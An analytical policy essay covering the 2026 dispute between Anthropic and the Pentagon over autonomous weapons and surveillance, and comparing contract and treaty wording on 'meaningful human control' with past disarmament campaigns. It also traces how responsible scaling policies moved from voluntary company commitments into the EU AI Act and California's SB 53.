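Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

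In the autumn of 2025 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

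Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that leave people out of the loop altogether and automate "selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected mainly that today's AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, and it had not accepted. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day.

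Article 36 argued instead that a person must judge each attack, however well the machine performs, because the law places its obligations on people. An argument based on reliability weakens as the models improve. It also leaves open how much a person must know or do when a weapon is only partly autonomous. Amodei described such weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", as vital to the defence of democracy.

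The government's objection was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If his account is right, the worry is reasonable, because commanders would not want to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. But the U.S. District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

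The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. However, the military had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.

### The wording OpenAI accepted

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause on the same page contains a narrower restriction. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation,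 or Department policy requires human control".

The clause forbids something only where another rule already requires human control, and American policy seldom does. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgement, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not mean manual control or a person in the loop. Someone must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A department lawyer could therefore argue that the policy does not require human control over an autonomous weapon. The clause would still apply where a statute requires a human decision, as the 1987 law on missile defences does.

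OpenAI offers two safeguards. First, it runs its models on cloud servers with its own filters and does not install them on devices in the field. It believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This is a real constraint for a drone that has lost its radio link, and Anthropic's contract did not have it. It is weaker for a weapon with a working connection, which could in principle receive its targets from a distant server. Second, OpenAI promises "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop", but these are the company's engineers and researchers, whereas campaigners mean the person who decides on the attack.

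OpenAI's second answer is that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its limits would survive if the government loosened them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court precedent that this appears incorrect. The wording gives them some support, because the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears only in the next sentence, on testing. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

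Neither company's wording would have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, which happened the day OpenAI published its terms, because people apparently approved that target.

### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. A formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

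In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no reasonable basis for the designation. She also noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The government's appeal in that case was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

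On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, holding by two votes to one that Hegseth had acted within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree, because it had overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the first designation is void and the second stands. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will decide how much control people must keep over a weapon.

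### Two arms makers

Arms makers cannot promise to stay out of weapons, so their policies concern the people who use the weapons. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms manufacturer, has committed itself to the 2020 ethical principles for AI of its customer, the Pentagon. Under these principles, defence personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. They must also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

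Helsing, a German defence company, took its language from engineering. When it launched its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it said the drone could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a data connection, while a human operator stayed "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. A person in the loop approves the attack, while a person on the loop can only interrupt it, and needs a working connection to do so. The most natural reading is that the operator picks a target and the drone finds it again after losing contact. If so, Helsing's drone comes much closer to Article 36's standard than the munition that circles a town looking for any tank. But the phrase would also fit a drone whose operator only watches.

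### The wordings compared

| Text | Object of control | Person responsible | Exceptions | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' letter, 2015 | The weapon, which must not be "beyond meaningful human control" | Governments, which would ban it | Defensive weapons | Nothing; it is an appeal |
| Founders' letter, 2017 | None named | Parties to the convention | None named | Nothing; it is an appeal |
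| Google, 2018 | The weapon, which Google will not build | Google | Military work other than weapons | Google answers to itself |
| Google, 2025 | The outcome, through "appropriate human oversight" | Google | No use is banned by name | Google answers to itself |
| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | The use, with no "lethal autonomous warfare" | The department | Partly autonomous weapons | A contractual claim, but Anthropic cannot detect a breach |
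| OpenAI's contract, 2026 | The weapon, where other rules require human control | The department, with OpenAI's filters and staff as a check | Every case in which no rule requires it | OpenAI may terminate |
| Lockheed Martin | The decision, with "appropriate" judgement | Defence personnel | Whatever "appropriate" permits | No penalty |
| Helsing, HX-2 | "Critical decisions" | The operator | Supervision may replace approval | No penalty |

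The campaign's full phrase, "meaningful human control", appears only in the researchers' letter. The contract OpenAI accepted includes the words "human control" but lets American law and policy determine when they apply. Google's and Lockheed Martin's texts use "appropriate", the qualifier the Pentagon prefers, and Amodei's "selecting and engaging targets" follows the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons. The demand for "all lawful uses" also came from the department. "Lethal autonomous warfare" and "independently direct" come from neither the campaign nor the Pentagon and seem to have been written for these contracts. None of the texts refers to individual attacks, which is where Article 36 wants human control to apply.

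Companies may have chosen the version of human control that was least burdensome to them. Anthropic excluded a use that nobody was known to be making, and Amodei was willing to revisit the exclusion. Google gave up its ban while the military market for AI was growing. OpenAI's clause adds little to rules the department already has, and the arms makers' wording fits products they already sell.

On the opposite reading, companies took the idea further than states did. For more than a year, Anthropic's unqualified exclusion was a contractual limit on what the world's most powerful military could do with an AI system. The department worked under it without complaint and granted the company a top secret clearance. Governments at the CCW have accepted nothing comparable. Anthropic knew of the threat when it refused to drop the exclusion, and it told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts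 worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The first reading fits the wordings better, and the second fits what Anthropic did. The missing unit also has a simpler explanation. Article 36 addresses its requirements to planners and operators, who can learn about a target area and answer for an attack. A company that supplies a general-purpose model doesn't know the target or time of an attack, so the most it can do is refuse certain uses as a condition of sale.

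A condition of sale binds only the customer who accepts it, and Hegseth reminded Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Congress could apply a limit to every supplier by writing directive 3000.09 into law or by withholding money from particular uses, options the Congressional Research Service set out in April. But if Congress enacted the directive as it stands, the standard would be "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Anthropic's exclusion would remain a private contract term.

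## Why did some campaign concepts spread while others stalled?

Governments and companies adopted the words "human control" but mostly left out "individual attacks". Other campaigns can help show whether this happened because of something in the phrase or happens to most such concepts. Three campaigns about other weapons ended in an international text, while two other causes that Charli Carpenter followed never got one.

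### Three campaigns that reached a text

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland decided to seek a ban on laser weapons that blind people. Some thirty armed forces took an interest in lasers, mostly for measuring distances and guiding munitions, but a beam that can destroy a tank's optical sensors can also destroy the eyes of its crew. The ICRC took up the issue in 1989. It held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 rather than trying to shame governments in public. It argued that the injury is sudden and permanent and that no prosthesis can restore sight. This helped answer the main objection to a ban, that blinding a soldier is better than killing one.

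The United States moved from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to supporting one, but it and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to blind. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain prevailed in a closed meeting, so the protocol that the CCW's parties adopted in October 1995 bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". It does not cover a range finder that blinds someone by accident. In June 2026, the ICRC cited the protocol as evidence that early action on autonomous weapons can work.

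Cluster munitions were an old weapon by the time governments banned them. They scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode lie in fields and streets like mines. At the CCW's review conference in 2006, only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on the subject. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

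That wording could have hurt the campaign, because any government could have announced that its own model had a low failure rate and left others to disprove the claim, one weapon at a time. Instead, campaigners and friendly governments treated the whole category as harmful, so a government that wanted an exception had to argue for it. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty, calls this "shifting the burden of proof".

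The final definition uses technical criteria rather than the word "unacceptable". It exempts a munition only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Negotiators completed the text on 30 May 2008, and 94 countries had signed by 4 December, according to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

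The third campaign involved some of the people who later promoted "meaningful human control". In 2009 the British group Landmine Action published a report by Richard Moyes, a future founder of Article 36, which grouped bombs, shells, rockets and mortars together as "explosive weapons". Moyes pointed out that governments already treat these weapons as special, since their police carry guns but do not shell citizens. The campaign came to focus on "explosive weapons in populated areas", and the founders of Article 36 lobbied on it with Oxfam, Save the Children and Human Rights Watch. Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* described the new group as a hub that the field had lacked, since most disarmament networks formed around one weapon and competed for money and attention.

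Campaigners wanted governments to stop using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns. In November 2022, after negotiations led by Ireland, more than eighty states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a political declaration in Dublin. It commits armed forces to "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when civilians are likely to suffer. The declaration is not binding, and the words "as appropriate" let each government choose between restricting and refraining.

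### Causes that nobody took up

Carpenter's interest in failed causes began at a meeting in Cologne in December 2006, where activists presented case studies, statistics and legal arguments on behalf of children whom foreign soldiers had fathered in wartime. At the end, UNICEF's representative said they remained "to be convinced of the merit" of treating these children as a specific group. Scholars had written little about such refusals at the time, because most studies of advocacy started from a successful campaign.

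Carpenter (2014) concludes in *"Lost" Causes* that whether an issue survives depends on relationships within advocacy networks. The leading organisations, or "gatekeepers", decide based on how they see its links to other issues, groups and people, not on its merit or how receptive the outside world is. She and her colleagues used surveys and the contents of organisations' websites to establish which issues were on the agenda, and held focus groups with practitioners to learn how people in leading organisations choose. Carpenter also tracked three new campaigns as they looked for support. The team coded 18 advocacy networks, according to *Researcher explores relative prominence of global policy issues* (2015), a report on one of her lectures in The Observer, a student newspaper.

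According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, gatekeepers look for an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and some emotional appeal. They also want an issue that differs from those they already have, but not by too much.

The campaign against infant male circumcision failed on nearly all of these counts. Opponents used slogans such as "His Body, His Choice" and presented the operation as a human rights violation. Amnesty International found the issue hard to adopt without medical proof of harm, and a campaign would have had to treat parents as the perpetrators. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV, so opposing it would have set one respected body against another. People in the focus groups cited parental and religious rights or compared the operation to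 vaccination, and a few laughed.

The success of the earlier campaign against female genital mutilation also hindered the new cause. Practitioners worried that the new cause would divert attention from that campaign, and they objected to comparisons between the two.

The second stalled cause had a better start. The Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict (CIVIC) wanted armed forces to help civilians they harm, even in lawful attacks. Carpenter's chapter title for this idea is "You Harm, You Help". International law requires reparation only for violations. CIVIC had allies in the US Congress, which funded aid for Iraqi war victims and named the fund after the group's founder, Marla Ruzicka, who was killed by a bomb in Baghdad in 2005. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan also made condolence payments at their own discretion. The idea therefore reached practice, the level of adoption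 at which "meaningful human control" is weakest, but did not become an international rule. By the gatekeepers' criteria, the likely obstacle was that there was no wrongdoer to blame, since CIVIC asked for help in cases where nobody had broken the law.

The campaign against autonomous weapons, the third that Carpenter studied, gives her theory its best support. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) contrasted landmines and blinding lasers, which had international norms against them, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which the leading organisations were ignoring. Academics had been warning about autonomy in weapons for years before Human Rights Watch joined them in November 2012. Within a year, although the weapons and the arguments against them had hardly changed, the CCW's parties had agreed to hold talks.

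Other things had changed, however. The Pentagon published its directive the same week as Human Rights Watch's report, and armed drones were constantly in the news. A leading organisation's support is also not always enough. At a youth seminar on disarmament, described in Duck of Minerva's *Observations from Day One of 3MSP-CMC*, incendiary weapons drew the smallest group, although they already had Human Rights Watch's support and a CCW protocol to build on. Workshop attendance is slight evidence, but it suggests that gatekeeping does not explain this case.

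Careers may matter as much as organisations, because disarmament professionals take their subjects and methods with them when they move between groups. Moyes went from Landmine Action to Article 36, which he founded with Thomas Nash, a leader of the cluster munitions campaign. In 2012 the two men, with Rappert and another colleague, published *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, an article on how civil society helps to set weapons standards. Moyes and Nash had already seen first-hand how a phrase gets into a treaty when they coined "meaningful human control".

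### Why governments banned one inhumane weapon and not another

Efforts to restrict cluster munitions stalled for decades before they succeeded, and the political scientist Elvira Rosert has studied why. When governments began negotiating the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1978, the agenda listed both napalm and cluster munitions as particularly inhumane weapons. In 1980 they adopted a protocol restricting incendiary weapons such as napalm, but none restricting cluster munitions.

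Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference between napalm and cluster munitions largely to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. She traced public and institutional debate about both weapons from 1945 to 1980. Napalm became known for burning Vietnamese children, while cluster munitions, which caused terrible wounds in the same war, never attracted comparable attention. On this account, campaigners' usual methods, such as framing an issue and pressuring governments, work much better on a weapon people have already heard of.

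Rosert's dissertation offers another explanation, that a norm against one weapon can make similar weapons look acceptable. She took this idea from Nina Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons. According to *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project summary from PRIF, the Frankfurt peace research institute where she worked on it, she used process tracing and content analysis to test whether the rules on incendiary weapons and landmines had protected cluster munitions in this way.

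If Rosert is right, campaigners for human control should expect something similar. A rule against weapons that nobody controls may make any weapon with a person at the console look acceptable. The 1987 US law on missile defences already had roughly this effect.

### The landmine method and autonomous weapons

Many of the people who campaign against autonomous weapons previously campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, where their central argument was that the weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the same argument against autonomous weapons would no longer hold once someone builds one that can make this distinction.

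In a separate comparison, the two scholars set the campaign beside those on blinding lasers and landmines. They looked at how the campaigners described the issue, whom they mobilised and which institution they worked in. The mobilisation was similar in all three cases and worked well, but autonomous weapons were harder to describe. A landmine is a recognisable object that causes a recognisable injury. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. It leaves no characteristic wound, and an autonomous drone may look the same as one that a pilot flies by remote control. The name "killer robots" attracted the press but also made the weapons sound like science fiction. Laser weapons had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats classed them as "future weapons" and turned their attention to napalm.

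Rosert and Sauer therefore made three recommendations. Campaigners should argue from human dignity, because the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person does not weaken as the machine improves. They should ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. And they should try to change the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not require, before considering moving the talks elsewhere.

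The events of 2026 support only part of this. Governments did converge on a duty, but it proved no harder to weaken than a ban, and they kept relying on consensus.

Rosert and Sauer had advised against leaving the CCW because, when they wrote, only thirty states wanted a ban and no influential government had taken the lead. The cluster munitions campaign left with the support of even fewer states. It and the landmine campaign each left after one failed review conference, but the campaign against killer robots had stayed through two by 2021. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* pointed out this difference and partly blamed the pandemic for the delay. The 2026 conference was the third, and by then 98 states supported a binding instrument, so a lack of support no longer explains why no government has led treaty talks outside the CCW, as Canada did on landmines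 and Norway on cluster munitions.

A better explanation is that some treaties can achieve more than others without the major powers. A landmine treaty without them still cleared minefields and helped victims in the countries that joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave out several of the states most likely to build them. The cluster munitions convention has a similar gap, since Russia, Ukraine and the United States don't belong to it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

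### Is vagueness an asset?

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made the best case for leaving the term vague. She began by showing how differently governments could interpret it. One could take it to mean that a person approves every action of a weapon, and another that an operator can veto what the weapon does. A third could be satisfied if humans wrote the original programming. An American delegate had suggested this last reading at the 2014 meeting in Geneva by implying that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, because humans write the software.

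Crootof thought the principle's vagueness might be its strength. States often agree on a vague principle and argue about its content afterwards. For example, they accept that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. The law of war already has two such tests for new weapons, which forbid those that are "by nature indiscriminate" and those that cause "unnecessary suffering". Both tests settle the extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about others. When campaigners argued that landmines were indiscriminate by nature, the United States replied that mines which deactivate themselves were not. Crootof expected states to define a test of human control gradually in the same way, as they applied it in their legal reviews of weapons.

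Crootof argued that no interpretation of "meaningful human control" should override existing duties under international humanitarian law. For example, a commander may have to choose between a guided missile and a bomber with a crew. The bomber might offer more human control, but the missile is often more accurate and puts no pilot at risk. Crootof would reject any definition that increases human control by putting soldiers and civilians in more danger.

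Crootof also denied that the phrase would close the "accountability gap", as Human Rights Watch had hoped it would. Even when a well-trained operator deploys a well-tested weapon on good information, the weapon may do something nobody expected. International criminal law punishes only wilful acts, so no one would be guilty. As a remedy, she proposes a separate system of liability, which she calls "war torts", to make states pay.

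Horowitz and Scharre worried that vague definitions could lead to bad policy, but they were just as critical of definitions that were too strict. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. A standard that slings and catapults also fail does not show what is new about autonomy. They preferred the campaign group Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information, which they defined as enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

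The same delegates had both definitions before them in the same year, which makes the outcomes easier to compare. The demand for full awareness disappeared, and the demand for a way to abort survived in a weaker form, as the ability to deactivate a weapon in time. Article 36's looser conditions spread further, so loose wording helped even among allies.

Crootof was partly right about the following decade, and so were Horowitz and Scharre. Governments gave "meaningful human control" some content in the list of measures that the Group drafted between 2024 and 2026. But Crootof's comparison with "unnecessary suffering" is imperfect, because that principle was already binding when governments argued over it, so a state with a doubtful weapon had to explain itself. "Meaningful human control" was still a proposal, and a government that disliked a strict reading could decline to accept it.

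The cluster munitions talks suggest that a vague term helps campaigners when governments have to justify exemptions from it. "Unacceptable harm" was as vague as "meaningful human control", but it covered every cluster munition until a government showed otherwise. A government that stayed silent would therefore have lost its weapon, whereas in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons it can stay silent and keep it.

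### Six explanations

The table compares six cases on the features that might explain why a concept spreads. The ratings are rough.

| Case | Vague wording | Words governments already used | Requirement instead of a ban | Trusted backers | Authors had access | Cheap for powerful states | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Binding protocol, 1995 |
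| Cluster munitions | At first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in a new forum | No | Binding convention without the major powers, 2008 |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas | Yes, through the qualifier | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political declaration, 2022 |
| Meaningful human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if loosely read | Consensus report without "meaningful", 2026 |
| Help for civilians after lawful attacks | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | In Washington | Yes | Payments at commanders' discretion |
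| Infant male circumcision | No | Yes | No | No | Little | Yes | None |

Three of the four concepts that spread were vague at some stage, and neither of the stalled ones was. Blinding lasers were the one concept that spread without being vague. Both binding treaties in the table, on blinding lasers and cluster munitions, ended with exact definitions. This supports the guess that vague wording helps a phrase in speeches but hinders it in law.

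Familiar wording explains less about which concepts spread than campaigners tend to think, because successful and stalled campaigns both used it. The laser ban drew on the old rule against unnecessary suffering. Campaigners called cluster munitions "de facto landmines" ten years after governments had banned landmines, and Article 36 quoted a British minister's promise back to him. But opponents of infant circumcision, whose campaign stalled, also used the established language of human rights, and CIVIC, which stalled too, asked armies to make a rule of something they already did. Familiar wording may still be necessary, since a diplomat needs some way to defend a new phrase at home.

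Asking for a requirement instead of a ban suited Geneva, where any party can block a prohibition. It gave governments that would never accept a ban, including Israel and the United States, something to negotiate over. It also suited explosive weapons, which no army would give up altogether. But this does not explain every case. Governments accepted bans on lasers and cluster munitions, while CIVIC's proposal made no progress internationally even though it was a requirement. Two of the three requirements in the table also ended in texts that let the states concerned decide how strict to be, which is harder to do with a ban on a defined object.

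Support from trusted bodies best distinguishes the concepts that spread from those that stalled. The ICRC backed all four concepts that spread, or something close to them, while the WHO and the UN's AIDS programme opposed the campaigners on circumcision. The timing fits this explanation less well for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012, before Article 36 had published the phrase, and the ICRC called for binding rules in 2021, six years after 28 states had spoken in favour of human control in some form. Support from trusted bodies can explain why governments discussed autonomous weapons, but not why they settled on this phrase.

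Access to the forum had little effect on whether a concept spread. At the 1995 review conference, non-governmental groups could attend sessions only as members of a government's delegation, but the laser ban still passed because Sweden, France and the ICRC worked for it inside the negotiations. Article 36 had thirteen years of briefing papers, side events and speaking time, and still has no treaty. A campaign probably needs a supporter inside the negotiations, but that supporter need not have coined its phrase.

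A low burden on powerful states explains what a text contains much better than whether one is adopted at all. The United States joined both the laser protocol, which left range finders and targeting lasers alone, and the Dublin declaration, which includes the phrase "as appropriate". The cluster munitions convention imposed a heavy burden, yet support for it also spread quickly, as *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) describes. The two stalled causes would have placed almost no burden on powerful states.

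A treaty can also become more burdensome for a state after it has joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and that same year five states bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

### Few cases, mostly winners

Six cases are too few to decide between six explanations. Almost any pattern in the table could be due to chance, and one more case might reverse it. For example, depleted uranium had a wide network of campaigners and a handful of governments calling for a ban, including Iraq, where American forces had used the munitions, but it never became a major cause. A full account of that campaign might weaken the case for familiar words, access, or both as explanations.

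Scholars have mostly studied campaigns that succeeded. Rosert and Sauer chose lasers and landmines because governments had regulated both, and they acknowledged that their method could not rank the factors behind success or show which combination is enough. Practical advice has the same bias. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on global campaigns, six non-governmental organisations and one think tank, all of which exist because somebody took up their cause. Carpenter did the most to correct this bias by studying causes that were still looking for support, but she could only study those whose advocates were persistent enough for her to find them.

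The explanations are also hard to separate. A gatekeeper is likely to choose a cause that has a familiar vocabulary, friendly governments and a chance of winning. If so, its support depends partly on how well it expects the cause to do, and the cause might have done well without it. Carpenter's focus groups show how practitioners talk about such choices, but the review in E-International Relations objected that the book does not examine the special interests that may shape them.

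Comparing rival wordings for the same weapon in the same forum would avoid some of these problems, because the states and the rules would also be the same. The Geneva record contains at least "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment", "context-appropriate human involvement" and the strict 2014 definition from the robot arms control committee. A researcher could use the first published text of each to rate how vague it was and how burdensome it would be for states to adopt, without looking at its later use, and then count the national statements and drafts that used it each year.

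## How did a voluntary safety policy for AI companies become law?

The people who designed the responsible scaling policy asked AI companies to adopt it voluntarily, whereas the advocacy groups in Geneva asked governments for a rule. Under such a policy, a developer publicly commits to continue AI development only with the safety measures that its models' capabilities require. When legislators in California and New York wanted to regulate these companies, most of the large ones already had one, and the legislators wrote the practice into law. The idea went from a blog post to a statute in two years, but neither state's law includes the promise to stop development if the safety measures are not in place.

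### The 2023 design

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described what any such policy should contain in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). ARC Evals was then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became independent that December as METR. It credited Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, with much of the "intellectual content and design", and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. The general design therefore came mainly from Christiano and ARC Evals, while Anthropic supplied the first working example. It is hard to separate the contributions further because ARC Evals had also been consulting several parties.

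Politicians began using the phrase almost immediately. ARC Evals could already link to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator.

The mechanism has four steps. The developer names a capability that its current protections could not handle. It runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and runs them often enough to catch early signs of that capability. If the signs appear, the developer must have specified protections in place before it continues, and it pauses if they are not ready. ARC Evals added a fifth component, accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the developer followed its policy and the developer could not rewrite the policy without anyone noticing.

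One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to be sure that no user could get such help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without restrictions. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to stop building models with that capability until its security improved. For a model that could cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought a policy might promise an indefinite pause.

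Because the document called for a pause only if tests found danger, people who disagreed about AI could all support it. Those who wanted a moratorium could expect the tests to trigger one, and those who thought the danger remote could expect the tests to find nothing. Both groups were relying on good tests, but ARC Evals warned that the science of evaluation was very new and might produce constant false alarms or miss real warnings.

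ARC Evals also foresaw that careful companies might stop scaling while careless ones continued. It suggested an exception for a developer that considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. That developer could keep scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

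The proposal divided people who worried about the same risks. Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for an AI pause had no coherent policy, whereas enacting good responsible scaling policies was a concrete and necessary first step. Siméon Campos disagreed in a post called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", which elifland (2023) listed for LessWrong readers in *Responsible Scaling Policies*. Campos complained that the policies left out basic parts of risk management and understated the danger.

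In October ARC Evals edited its post because readers feared people would see the policies as a substitute for regulation. The new text described the policies as a first step for companies, "rather than designed for policymakers".

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

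The Seoul commitments dropped "scaling" from the name but kept recognisably the same mechanism as in 2023. Companies were to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, assess whether a model had crossed them, and explain their protections, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

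Two changes gave the companies more discretion. ARC Evals had wanted them to say which dangerous capabilities their protections could not handle, but the Seoul text also let them define thresholds by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. A company confident in its safeguards could therefore conclude that a very capable model was still below the threshold. Companies also only had to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public took part in assessing risks, and no government could punish a company for breaking any of these commitments.

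### Europe attaches a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, but must then show compliance by other means.

Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, define risk tiers, test their models, apply safeguards, and develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the act allows it to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

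Europe kept the pause requirement, although the company first judges whether it has to stop. The Commission's AI Office can question that judgement, which no authority could do under the Seoul commitments.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU act and for the laws in California and New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that regulation should require developers to implement and publish such frameworks.

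### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Written by Senator Scott Wiener, it would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

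The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its review of test results before releasing a model.

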